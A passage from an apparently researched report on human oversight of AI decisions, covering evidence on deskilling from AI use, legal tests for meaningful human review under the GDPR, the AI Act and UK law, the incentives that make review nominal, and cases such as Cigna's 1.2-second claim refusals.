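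The Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), ran for three years at a single hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Okumura and colleagues matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with adenoma detection rates of at least 25% improved over time, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

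Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. A doctor who would have gained five percentage points through experience but lost two because of AI would still show a gain of three. Like the Polish study, the Japanese one had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

### Could all three results be right?

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
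|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced | Experience varied, but no novices |
| When they worked without AI | On days when it was off | Before they had it and after its removal | In rooms that didn't have it |
| What the researchers counted | Patients with an adenoma | Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Patients with an adenoma |
| Length of study | 6 months | Up to 3 years and 7 months | 3 years |
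| Change in unaided detection | Fell by 6.0 points | No significant change | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between Poland and Norway. When the researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI changes where doctors look, the effect might be strongest while they alternate between working with and without it, and fade once they stop using it. The Japanese result counts against this explanation, because doctors there also seem to have worked both with and without AI during the same period, but their unaided detection didn't fall.

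The two studies may also differ because the Norwegian one didn't count adenomas under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook. Doctors who had become slightly less careful could miss more of these tiny growths while still finding the larger ones. In that case, AI would have caused a decline in both countries, but only the Polish study would have detected it. The decline would be less dangerous than it sounds, because tiny growths rarely become cancer.

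Chance could account for much of the disagreement. The results for the experienced Norwegian doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The smallest fall compatible with the Polish results is less than two points, so a true fall of two to five points would fit both studies. If AI had the same effect on experienced doctors in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two results about 7% of the time. That is unusual, but not enough to be sure that the countries really differed.

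Together, the three studies make a large and lasting loss of skill unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest or temporary one.

Even a modest loss of skill could matter if doctors often work without AI. Suppose a hospital finds adenomas in 30% of patients before it adopts AI. AI then raises that rate by eight percentage points when it is on, as in the 44 trials, but lowers it by six points when it is off, as in Poland. The hospital would find adenomas in 38% of patients examined with AI and 24% of those examined without it. Its overall detection rate would be higher than before if it used AI in more than 43% of examinations.

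The benefit may be smaller, however. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the unaided doctors in those trials may have been performing below their usual level because they regularly worked with AI. If AI adds only eight percentage points to the lower rate of 24%, the hospital would reach 32% with AI and would have to use it in more than 75% of examinations to benefit overall. Zhou replies that nobody can judge this without checking which trials used doctors who had worked with AI before.

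### Lawyers, call-centre workers and pilots

The strongest evidence about professionals outside medicine comes from an experiment with patent lawyers, and its average result is evidence against deskilling. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes the three-month experiment, in which Autor and colleagues gave only some of the lawyers AI for drafting patents. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, independent raters scored the lawyers' work without knowing who had used AI. The newsletter The Signal reports that 133 lawyers at 11 US firms took part.

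At the end, everyone did a task without AI. The lawyers who had been using AI scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those who had not, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 63% of the comparison group. Because the researchers assigned AI at random, the lawyers' original ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

Senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations, while junior lawyers gained nothing on average. Juniors who had used AI were more likely to do well, and also more likely to do badly, than juniors who had worked without it. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others.

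The trial lasted only three months, and lawyers who could already write a good patent draft were unlikely to forget how in that time. Still, it shows that regular use of AI needn't make experienced professionals worse at working alone, and can make them better. The lawyers may have picked up ideas from the AI's drafts and used them in their own.

Call-centre workers also seem to have learned from AI. Yao cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-service staff handled chats faster when their AI assistant broke down than they had before they got it. Some of this gain may have come from more experience in the job, and faster chats aren't necessarily better.

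Research on pilots covers much longer exposure to automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots did well at manual flying but had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

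This suggests that professionals should practise thinking through a problem as well as carrying out the solution. But it doesn't establish that automation caused the pilots' difficulties. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well the pilots did these tasks before they used automation, so some may never have been good at them.

### Learning new skills with AI

Professionals also have to keep learning, and AI can hinder this. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Half the engineers could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but the difference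 wasn't statistically significant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. If so, using AI can deprive engineers of practice at the skill they most need for checking its code.

Trio was new to every participant, so the experiment is evidence only about the first hour of learning. The engineers who used AI might catch up after a month of using Trio at work. Anthropic, where the researchers carried out the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The engineers without AI did better at every level of experience, so the problem may not be limited to beginners.

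Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| How engineers used AI | Number | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
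| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The engineers who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those who worked without it, or better. However, these groups were very small, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have done well because they were more curious. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless as long as people ask for explanations.

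Other experiments on learning have had mixed results on whether access to AI is harmful overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a trial in which AI neither harmed nor improved law students' independent legal reasoning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people practising logic puzzles improved less with cheap access to AI than with none, but the statistical evidence for the difference was weak.

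Liu and colleagues found that people solved fewer problems unaided after 10 to 15 minutes with AI, but also that such a test can easily exaggerate the harm. In their first fractions experiment, participants who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74%. The researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had AI, because people who were bad at fractions could get the answers from the assistant. The AI group therefore kept more weak participants. When the researchers repeated the experiment and screened everyone with a test before the AI was available, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

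In the repeat experiment, people who had mainly asked the assistant for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on their own first test, while people who never had AI scored about the same on both. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, working it out feels slow, which makes them more likely to ask again. This would explain a drop in effort better than a loss of ability.

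Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 to study changes in skill that hour-long experiments can't show. The website doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users whose practice fitted this pattern more closely improved more slowly. Users who were one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain.

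However, among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person, practice patterns had no significant link to how fast they improved. Among contestants who had started on Codeforces in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a bigger shift towards the AI pattern was associated with better team scores, although the evidence was borderline. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

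That is plausible, but the patterns are an indirect measure of AI use. A programmer who tests code carefully before submitting it would also need fewer attempts. If AI had caused the shift towards these patterns, we might expect it to coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, but it didn't clearly coincide with either. The ordinary users were also still improving, though more slowly, so the study doesn't show that they lost skill.

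### Ways to prevent deskilling

The obvious remedy is for people to work without AI from time to time. *AI as Teammate* notes that deskilling is easier to detect than other kinds of harm to learning, because there are earlier results to compare with. Regular sessions without AI would give people practice and also provide results for later comparison. In the benefits office, each caseworker could decide three of the day's sixty files without seeing the AI's recommendation. At ten minutes a file, this would take half an hour a day.

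It is less clear that regular sessions without AI would preserve people's skills. The Polish clinics in effect already had them, because nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period were done without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent it. If the cause was a change in habits, doctors may need reminders more than extra practice. No study here has randomly assigned some professionals to regular sessions without AI and compared their skills with those of colleagues who use it all the time.

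Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving trainees and early-career doctors priority for AI, because it helped them find more polyps and didn't help experienced doctors. This makes sense for today's patients, but trainees also have the most to learn, and the results from junior patent lawyers suggest that AI replaces learning for some of them. A hospital could give trainees AI for most examinations and regularly test them without it to see whether they are still improving.

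Another approach is to change when people use AI. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to *Managing the Human Fallback*. The caseworkers could note which facts would decide a claim before they open the recommendation. This would give them practice at the kind of thinking the pilots found hard, but there is no evidence yet on whether Shell's rule works.

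AI systems can also offer hints in place of answers. Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. A standard version of ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades by 17% in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without harming exam results. Hints are less suitable for someone who has to finish a job. A lawyer with a deadline won't want an assistant that replies with a question, and may switch to one that writes the draft.

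Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to reduce people's dependence on AI without restricting its use. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in the UK practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most participants had an assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers only on request. After each practice problem, some received feedback on how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to watch for in their understanding. Others earned points for doing the work themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

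| | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test. They were about as likely as the AI-only group to ask for a complete answer at least once, but less likely to do it again on the next problem. The points made people use the assistant less but had no significant effect on the number of complete answers they asked for or on their test scores. This suggests that using AI less isn't enough to improve learning if people still ask it for complete answers.

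The evidence that the feedback helped is fairly weak. The estimated improvement in test scores was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test, but the 95% confidence interval just includes the possibility of no effect. Even with feedback, people did no better than those who had practised without AI. There may also have been little harm to prevent, because the AI-only group didn't score significantly worse than the group without AI. Maier and colleagues think this is because people had to ask for a complete answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did so, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' larger experiment on fractions said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

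If that explanation is right, a small design change could help as much as the feedback. The benefits office could show caseworkers the relevant payslips first and reveal the recommended decision only when they click for it. However, Maier and colleagues tested people who were practising school mathematics for a single session and had nothing else to do. Caseworkers with sixty files to clear would probably click to see the recommendation every time.

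## What makes human oversight merely nominal

Warnings about errors and regular practice without AI would not help a skilled caseworker who has no time to check the AI's output, because the problem is how the office has arranged the work.

### Two definitions

Under a functional definition, oversight is nominal if outcomes would be the same without the reviewer. Under a structural definition, it is nominal if the organisation withholds the information, time, authority or incentives the reviewer needs.

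The functional definition is appealing because it judges oversight by its results. A family that loses its rent support by mistake wants the decision corrected, and knowing why nobody corrected it is little comfort. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also judges oversight by its results. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

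However, the functional definition also covers the other two problems. Suppose the caseworkers have plenty of time but accept every recommendation out of habit. They overrely whenever they accept a mistake they could have noticed, and their oversight is also nominal because outcomes would be the same without them. Oversight is nominal too when caseworkers read every file but have lost the ability to spot a mistake. The definition therefore makes overreliance and deskilling causes of nominal oversight, regardless of the evidence. If an inspector reported only "nominal oversight", the office wouldn't know whether to lower its quotas or retrain its staff.

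This report uses the structural definition of nominal oversight because it keeps overreliance, deskilling and nominal oversight distinct. An office can have one without the others, and researchers can investigate whether one leads to another.

Ruth, an imaginary caseworker, shows how the functional and structural definitions differ. She is skilled and sceptical, but she has 90 seconds per file, and working out a claim takes ten minutes. She can notice a wrong date of birth, but she can't compare six months of payslips to find out whether a payment was a one-off. Her oversight is real under the functional definition because she changes some outcomes, but under the structural definition it is nominal for every kind of error that takes longer than 90 seconds to find. The structural definition seems closer to the truth, and it means that a review can be real for some errors and nominal for others.

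Colin, a hypothetical reviewer, has ample time, sees the whole file and can change any decision without getting into trouble. He checks every claim properly but never overrides the AI, because it is never wrong. On the functional definition, his oversight is nominal, although he does everything anyone could ask of him. A defender of that definition could amend it so that oversight is nominal only if outcomes would be the same without the reviewer even when the system made mistakes. The amended definition correctly excludes Colin's oversight, but it still counts oversight by careless or deskilled reviewers as nominal.

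Dawn overrides one recommendation in ten at random. Suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 claims right and each claim has two possible answers. Her 100 overrides will correct about 5 errors and create about 95, so the number of right decisions falls from 950 to about 860. Her oversight isn't nominal on the functional definition, because she changes many outcomes, but it would fail the EDPS's test because it makes decisions worse. On the structural definition, her oversight is nominal if the office demands a 10% override rate to impress its auditors and gives her no time to work out which recommendations to override. It isn't nominal if she has everything she needs to review the claims properly but doesn't make the effort.

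An office can meet all four conditions of the structural definition and still have reviewers who catch nothing. But an inspector can check those conditions from staff rotas, screens and written instructions before anyone comes to harm. The functional test, by contrast, requires knowing what would have happened without the reviewer, which usually takes an experiment.

### The four conditions

The EDPS takes a similar list from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that effective oversight requires a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions". The means of intervening and the agency to override together roughly correspond to authority. Fitting intentions are the reviewer's own motives, whereas incentives are what the organisation rewards and punishes. A spiteful reviewer in a well-run office would not meet Sterz and colleagues'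 requirements, but wouldn't make the office's oversight nominal in the structural sense. The EDPS discusses time separately, as something organisations should provide.

**Information.** Reviewers need to see the facts that would reveal a mistake, including facts the system didn't use. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person has a protected address. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the empty field, a mistake that a person who can ask about it will avoid. Reviewers can also be given too much data, since an algorithm may use thousands of data points, more than anyone can take in. A risk score of 0.5 helps only if the reviewer knows what it is based on and how it compares with other scores.

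Reviewers need enough time to find the errors the system actually makes, and how much is enough depends on the decision. The EDPS points out that someone can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. A 90-second limit might be more than enough for the first task and far too short for the second.

**Authority.** Reviewers need the practical means to override a system as well as permission. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a manager receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming and sees that it refers to the wrong person, but nobody has shown the manager how to change the record. Some systems also offer only "yes" or "no" where a person working alone would have found a compromise, such as approving a claim for three months and asking for another payslip.

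**Incentives.** Reviewers need a reason to check, or at least no strong reason not to. The EDPS cites Poland's employment service, where some local managers discouraged overrides, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets rewarded staff for issuing debt notices quickly. The Dutch guide also warns against punishing reviewers for mistakes, because they may stop challenging the algorithm, but it accepts that wrong decisions should have some consequences.

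A sensible test of the incentive condition is whether someone who checks carefully ends up worse off at work than a colleague who doesn't, for example because she misses her target and gets a poor appraisal. A lack of extra pay for the effort of checking is too broad a test, because few employers offer such pay and almost all salaried review would count as nominal.

The four conditions leave out competence because including it would make every case of deskilling a case of nominal oversight. This omission is awkward when an office assigns reviews to temporary staff who have never learned the benefit rules, because the office is clearly at fault. Part of that fault is withholding information, such as the rules and the system's known weaknesses. But a reviewer can have all the rules and still lack the judgment to apply them, so competence needs a separate check.

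### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so applying it requires distinguishing real human review from empty review. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three grounds on which organisations may make solely automated decisions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

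Article 22's restriction on fully automated decisions doesn't apply if someone takes a meaningful part in making the decision. If the decision is fully automated and rests on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention afterwards.

The EU's privacy regulators don't accept token reviews. Under their guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements are mostly structural and don't include a minimum number of overrides, so a reviewer like Colin could meet them without ever changing a decision.

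#### The SCHUFA ruling

The EU's Court of Justice came closer to a functional test in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Without that ruling, the woman might have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything.

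The ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having someone else sign it. But it doesn't define "strongly" or specify what a lender's employee would have to do for the decision to count as human. An employee who checks every application carefully and nearly always agrees with a very accurate score might look much the same in the records as one who never checks. A test based only on how often they agree would miss the difference in their reasons for agreeing.

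#### The Dutch regulator and the EDPS

Dutch authorities often use algorithms to choose whom to investigate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that they may do this without a specific law if they have already dealt with the risk of discrimination and meaningful human intervention follows. The regulator had doubts about the tax authority, the Belastingdienst, which either didn't always provide such intervention or couldn't yet prove that it did.

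Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' 2025 guide contains questions about how many cases reviewers handle each day, whether overriding the algorithm has bad consequences for them, and when they become involved, but it sets no pass mark. The guide suggests that if a person first sees a case after the algorithm has produced a complete answer, the decision has in effect already been made, although a thorough review at that point can still be meaningful. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator's July announcement of the final version, says that human intervention must contribute to the decision and not just be symbolic.

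Competence is one of the guide's main subjects. The guide says reviewers should understand roughly how the algorithm works, and it asks whether they could make the decision without it, which a deskilled reviewer might be unable to do. If a case needs more than one kind of expertise, such as medical and statistical, the guide suggests using a team, since one person may not be able to master both.

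The EDPS also includes competence, defining the person who oversees a system as someone with proper training and enough authority to override it. Its document gives practical advice and expressly does not interpret the law. It recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and arrange oversight accordingly. The benefits office would then have to treat its system's "advice" as decisions.

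#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 mentions competence only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer must have.

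High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs and tools that score people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards companies need weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

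In December 2026, Article 22 of the GDPR is in force, but Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't yet bind anyone. The GDPR may change too. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed their position on amendments in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the Parliament.

#### The UK's 2025 Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation must consider how far the decision results from profiling when judging whether human involvement is meaningful. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

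The Act also allows most fully automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British organisations therefore have less to gain than EU ones from pretending that a person decided.

The Act's test doesn't mention competence, but the UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Human review*, says reviewers should have appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence, and a manageable caseload. The guidance also confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

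| Source | What makes human involvement count | Is competence a condition? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision isn't based solely on automated processing | Not mentioned |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Oversight is more than a token gesture | Yes |
| SCHUFA ruling | The lender doesn't draw strongly on the score | Not addressed |
| Dutch guidance | The person can influence the outcome and weigh all relevant factors | Yes |
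| EDPS | The person's involvement improves decisions | Yes, for anyone who oversees a system |
| EU AI Act | People can understand, override and stop the system | Yes, mainly through Article 26 |
| UK Act of 2025 | Human involvement is meaningful | Not in the Act, but in the regulator's guidance |

If human oversight counts only when the reviewers are competent, an office could fall out of compliance without changing anything. Its caseworkers might be able to judge a claim when the system arrives but no longer able to three years later. Under the EU guidelines, their review could then stop counting as human involvement, while under the structural definition the office would have a deskilling problem. People can therefore use different terms for the same facts depending on whether they are arguing a legal dispute or discussing how to fix the office.

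### Why organisations drift into empty review

#### Rising caseloads

Organisations rarely set out to create a pointless job, but they often buy AI systems to save time, and much of the time they can save comes from having people spend less of it on each case. If reviewing a recommendation takes as long as deciding the case, the system saves no labour.

Suppose a full check takes ten minutes, so a caseworker can do 42 in a seven-hour day. If the office raises the daily quota to 60 files, she can fully check 70% of them, provided she accepts the rest unread. At 120 files she can check 35%, and at 280 files, which is Ruth's 90 seconds each, 15%. Each increase may look safe to her manager because missed errors don't appear in the figures unless claimants complain, so the office can end up with almost no real review without anyone having decided to abolish it.

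#### Someone to blame

A reviewer is useful to an organisation even if she never catches an error, because her name is on the decision. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EDPS explains Elish's idea as the human operator absorbing the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

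If a refusal is wrong, the benefits office can say that a trained member of staff approved it, without discussing why it gave her 90 seconds to review it. This can happen even if the office didn't plan it. The Dutch guide cites a warning from Ben Green and Ben Wagner, two critics of relying on human oversight, that reviewers can be blamed for an organisation's choice to use a badly designed system.

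Blame could make reviewers careful if they had time to check and if all mistakes carried the same penalty. But a caseworker who wrongly follows the system can point to its recommendation, while one who wrongly overrides it takes the blame alone. Suppose a wrong override gets her into twice as much trouble as a wrong acceptance. If she wants to avoid trouble, she should override only when she is more than two-thirds sure that the system is wrong. She will therefore let a refusal stand even when she thinks there is a 60% chance that the family was wrongly refused.

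#### The price of vigilance

Even an organisation that wants real review may find it hard to pay for, because keeping people checking a system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

If a check takes effort the reviewer values at €1 and always finds any error, a bonus for each caught error must exceed €20 to make checking worthwhile when the system is wrong 5% of the time, and €1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Over 1,000 files, the office would pay about €1,000 in either case, as about 50 bonuses of €20 or one of €1,000.

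The cost rises much more if the office pays a fixed amount for each right decision instead of rewarding caught errors. With an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who skips the check loses that payment only once in 1,000 files, so the payment has to be more than €1,000 to make checking worthwhile. The office also has to pay it for each of the 999 files that the system got right without her.

| | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 0.1% of the time |
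|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 files | 50 | 1 |
| Payment at which checking breaks even | €20 | €1,000 |
| Total cost if the office pays for caught errors | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Total cost if the office pays for right decisions | €20,000 | €1,000,000 |

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that this problem is quite general. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort is at least

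C ÷ p

where p is the system's error rate and C depends on the level of effort. Paying people according to random spot checks doesn't solve the problem, because most of the files in the sample will also be ones the system got right. Neither does paying them for agreeing with a colleague.

More complicated payment schemes might be cheaper, but Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of any scheme based only on the accuracy of final decisions grows without limit as errors get rarer. For someone who cares only about the expected amount of money, the minimum cost grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. As the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, that minimum rises by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 50 for simple schemes. The proof doesn't show that a scheme this cheap exists, so the true cost could be higher.

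Paying for caught errors avoids the rising total, but the office has to establish the right answer every time a caseworker overrides the system. A prize of €1,000 also tempts caseworkers to gamble, since an override with only a 5% chance of being right earns €50 on average. The office would have to penalise wrong overrides, which could discourage caseworkers from making right ones.

Reviewers also respond to what they think the error rate is, and they may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies how such misperceptions affect effort as AI improves. If the system is wrong 5% of the time but a caseworker thinks it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she will value a €20 bonus for catching an error at 2 cents per file and won't put in €1 worth of effort to earn it.

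These models assume that people care only about money and effort. Real caseworkers may check a file because they don't want a family to lose its home, and many professionals do careful work on a fixed salary. But two experiments provide some evidence for the basic mechanism. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also spent less time on each application with the stronger AI than with the weaker one. The stakes in both experiments were lower than the loss of a home, so professional conscience may matter more at work than it did there.

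The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways to respond to the contracting problem, each of which Bastani and Cachon consider rational in some circumstances: limiting the use of advanced AI, relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. An organisation can also keep the reviewer without paying for vigilance, which is the cheapest way to satisfy a rule that requires a human reviewer but makes the oversight nominal.

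Yin and colleagues propose rewarding people for catching errors that the organisation has planted. The office might plant wrong recommendations in 2% of files and pay slightly more than €50 for each one a caseworker corrects. Checking would then be worthwhile however rarely the system made real mistakes, and the bonuses would cost about €1,000 per 1,000 files. The office would already know the right answers, so it wouldn't have to investigate every override before paying.

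The scheme works only if caseworkers can't tell planted errors from ordinary files. Otherwise they could collect the bonuses and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the system's past mistakes that people corrected, because these look like real errors. If a caseworker missed a planted refusal, the office would also have to stop the letter before it reached a claimant. Bonuses also wouldn't enable Ruth to do a ten-minute check in 90 seconds.

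## Evidence that human review of AI decisions is often empty

In recruitment, health insurance, job centres and ride-hailing, investigators have found human reviewers who changed little or nothing. Their evidence often shows that nobody looked properly at individual cases, but it rarely shows how many decisions were wrong, because finding out would require deciding a sample of them again.

### Recruiters and low-scoring candidates

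Many employers use software that gives each job candidate a "fit" score. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, says in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it dealt with thought the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went through. The ICO concluded that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

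In one example, the software marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them, so whether oversight is real or nominal can vary between candidates handled by the same manager.

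The manager ignored the training, which looks like deference to the scores, but the ICO also points to the high volume of applications, so lack of time may be another explanation. If the software gives low scores to 1,700 of 2,000 applicants and each application takes three minutes to read, the manager needs 85 hours to review the low scorers for a single vacancy. A manager without that much time can't follow an instruction to review everyone. The ICO doesn't report how much time managers had, so we can't tell how far each explanation applies. It also doesn't report how many employers or candidates were affected.

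Managers who skip the low scorers also have little chance of discovering that the scores are wrong. They will probably notice when a weak candidate with a green score does badly at interview, but they never interview the strong candidates with red scores.

Recruiters can feel in control while checking very little. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who had used generative AI in hiring. Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves. Yet one said she didn't need to double-check which candidates her AI tool filtered out. Another "almost blindly" advanced the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was responsible for what the agent did.

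AI also shaped the material the recruiters reviewed. They used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and to summarise interviews. One recruiter said people very rarely went back to the transcript. A hiring manager who sees only the summary can't notice what it leaves out, however carefully they read it.

Recruiters who trusted a filter without checking it were deferring to it, but some recruiters were also under pressure, because their companies had told them to use more AI and they were receiving large numbers of applications written with AI. The interviews can't show how common any of this is, since only 41 of the 560 people the researchers contacted through LinkedIn expressed interest. Nobody measured how good the recruiters' decisions were.

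### Insurance claims refused in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large US health insurer. The records showed that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 requests.

The refusals came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions Cigna considers it acceptable for. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal, and a doctor signs off on the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors didn't see patients' records, and one said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, confirmed that no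 doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to pay routine claims faster. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". From Muney's description, it does seem to be a simple matching list and not AI in the modern sense. But a doctor with 1.2 seconds and no patient file is in the same position whether a list or a language model produced the refusal.

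If the records and the former employees are right, the fault lay in the arrangement, since even a doctor who distrusted PxDx would have had no file to check. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. Muney said that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and the arithmetic supports this. At ten minutes each, 300,000 reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full-time for two months.

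A refusal made in 1.2 seconds can still be correct if the list behind it is accurate, but at least one was wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. It upheld the refusal on appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

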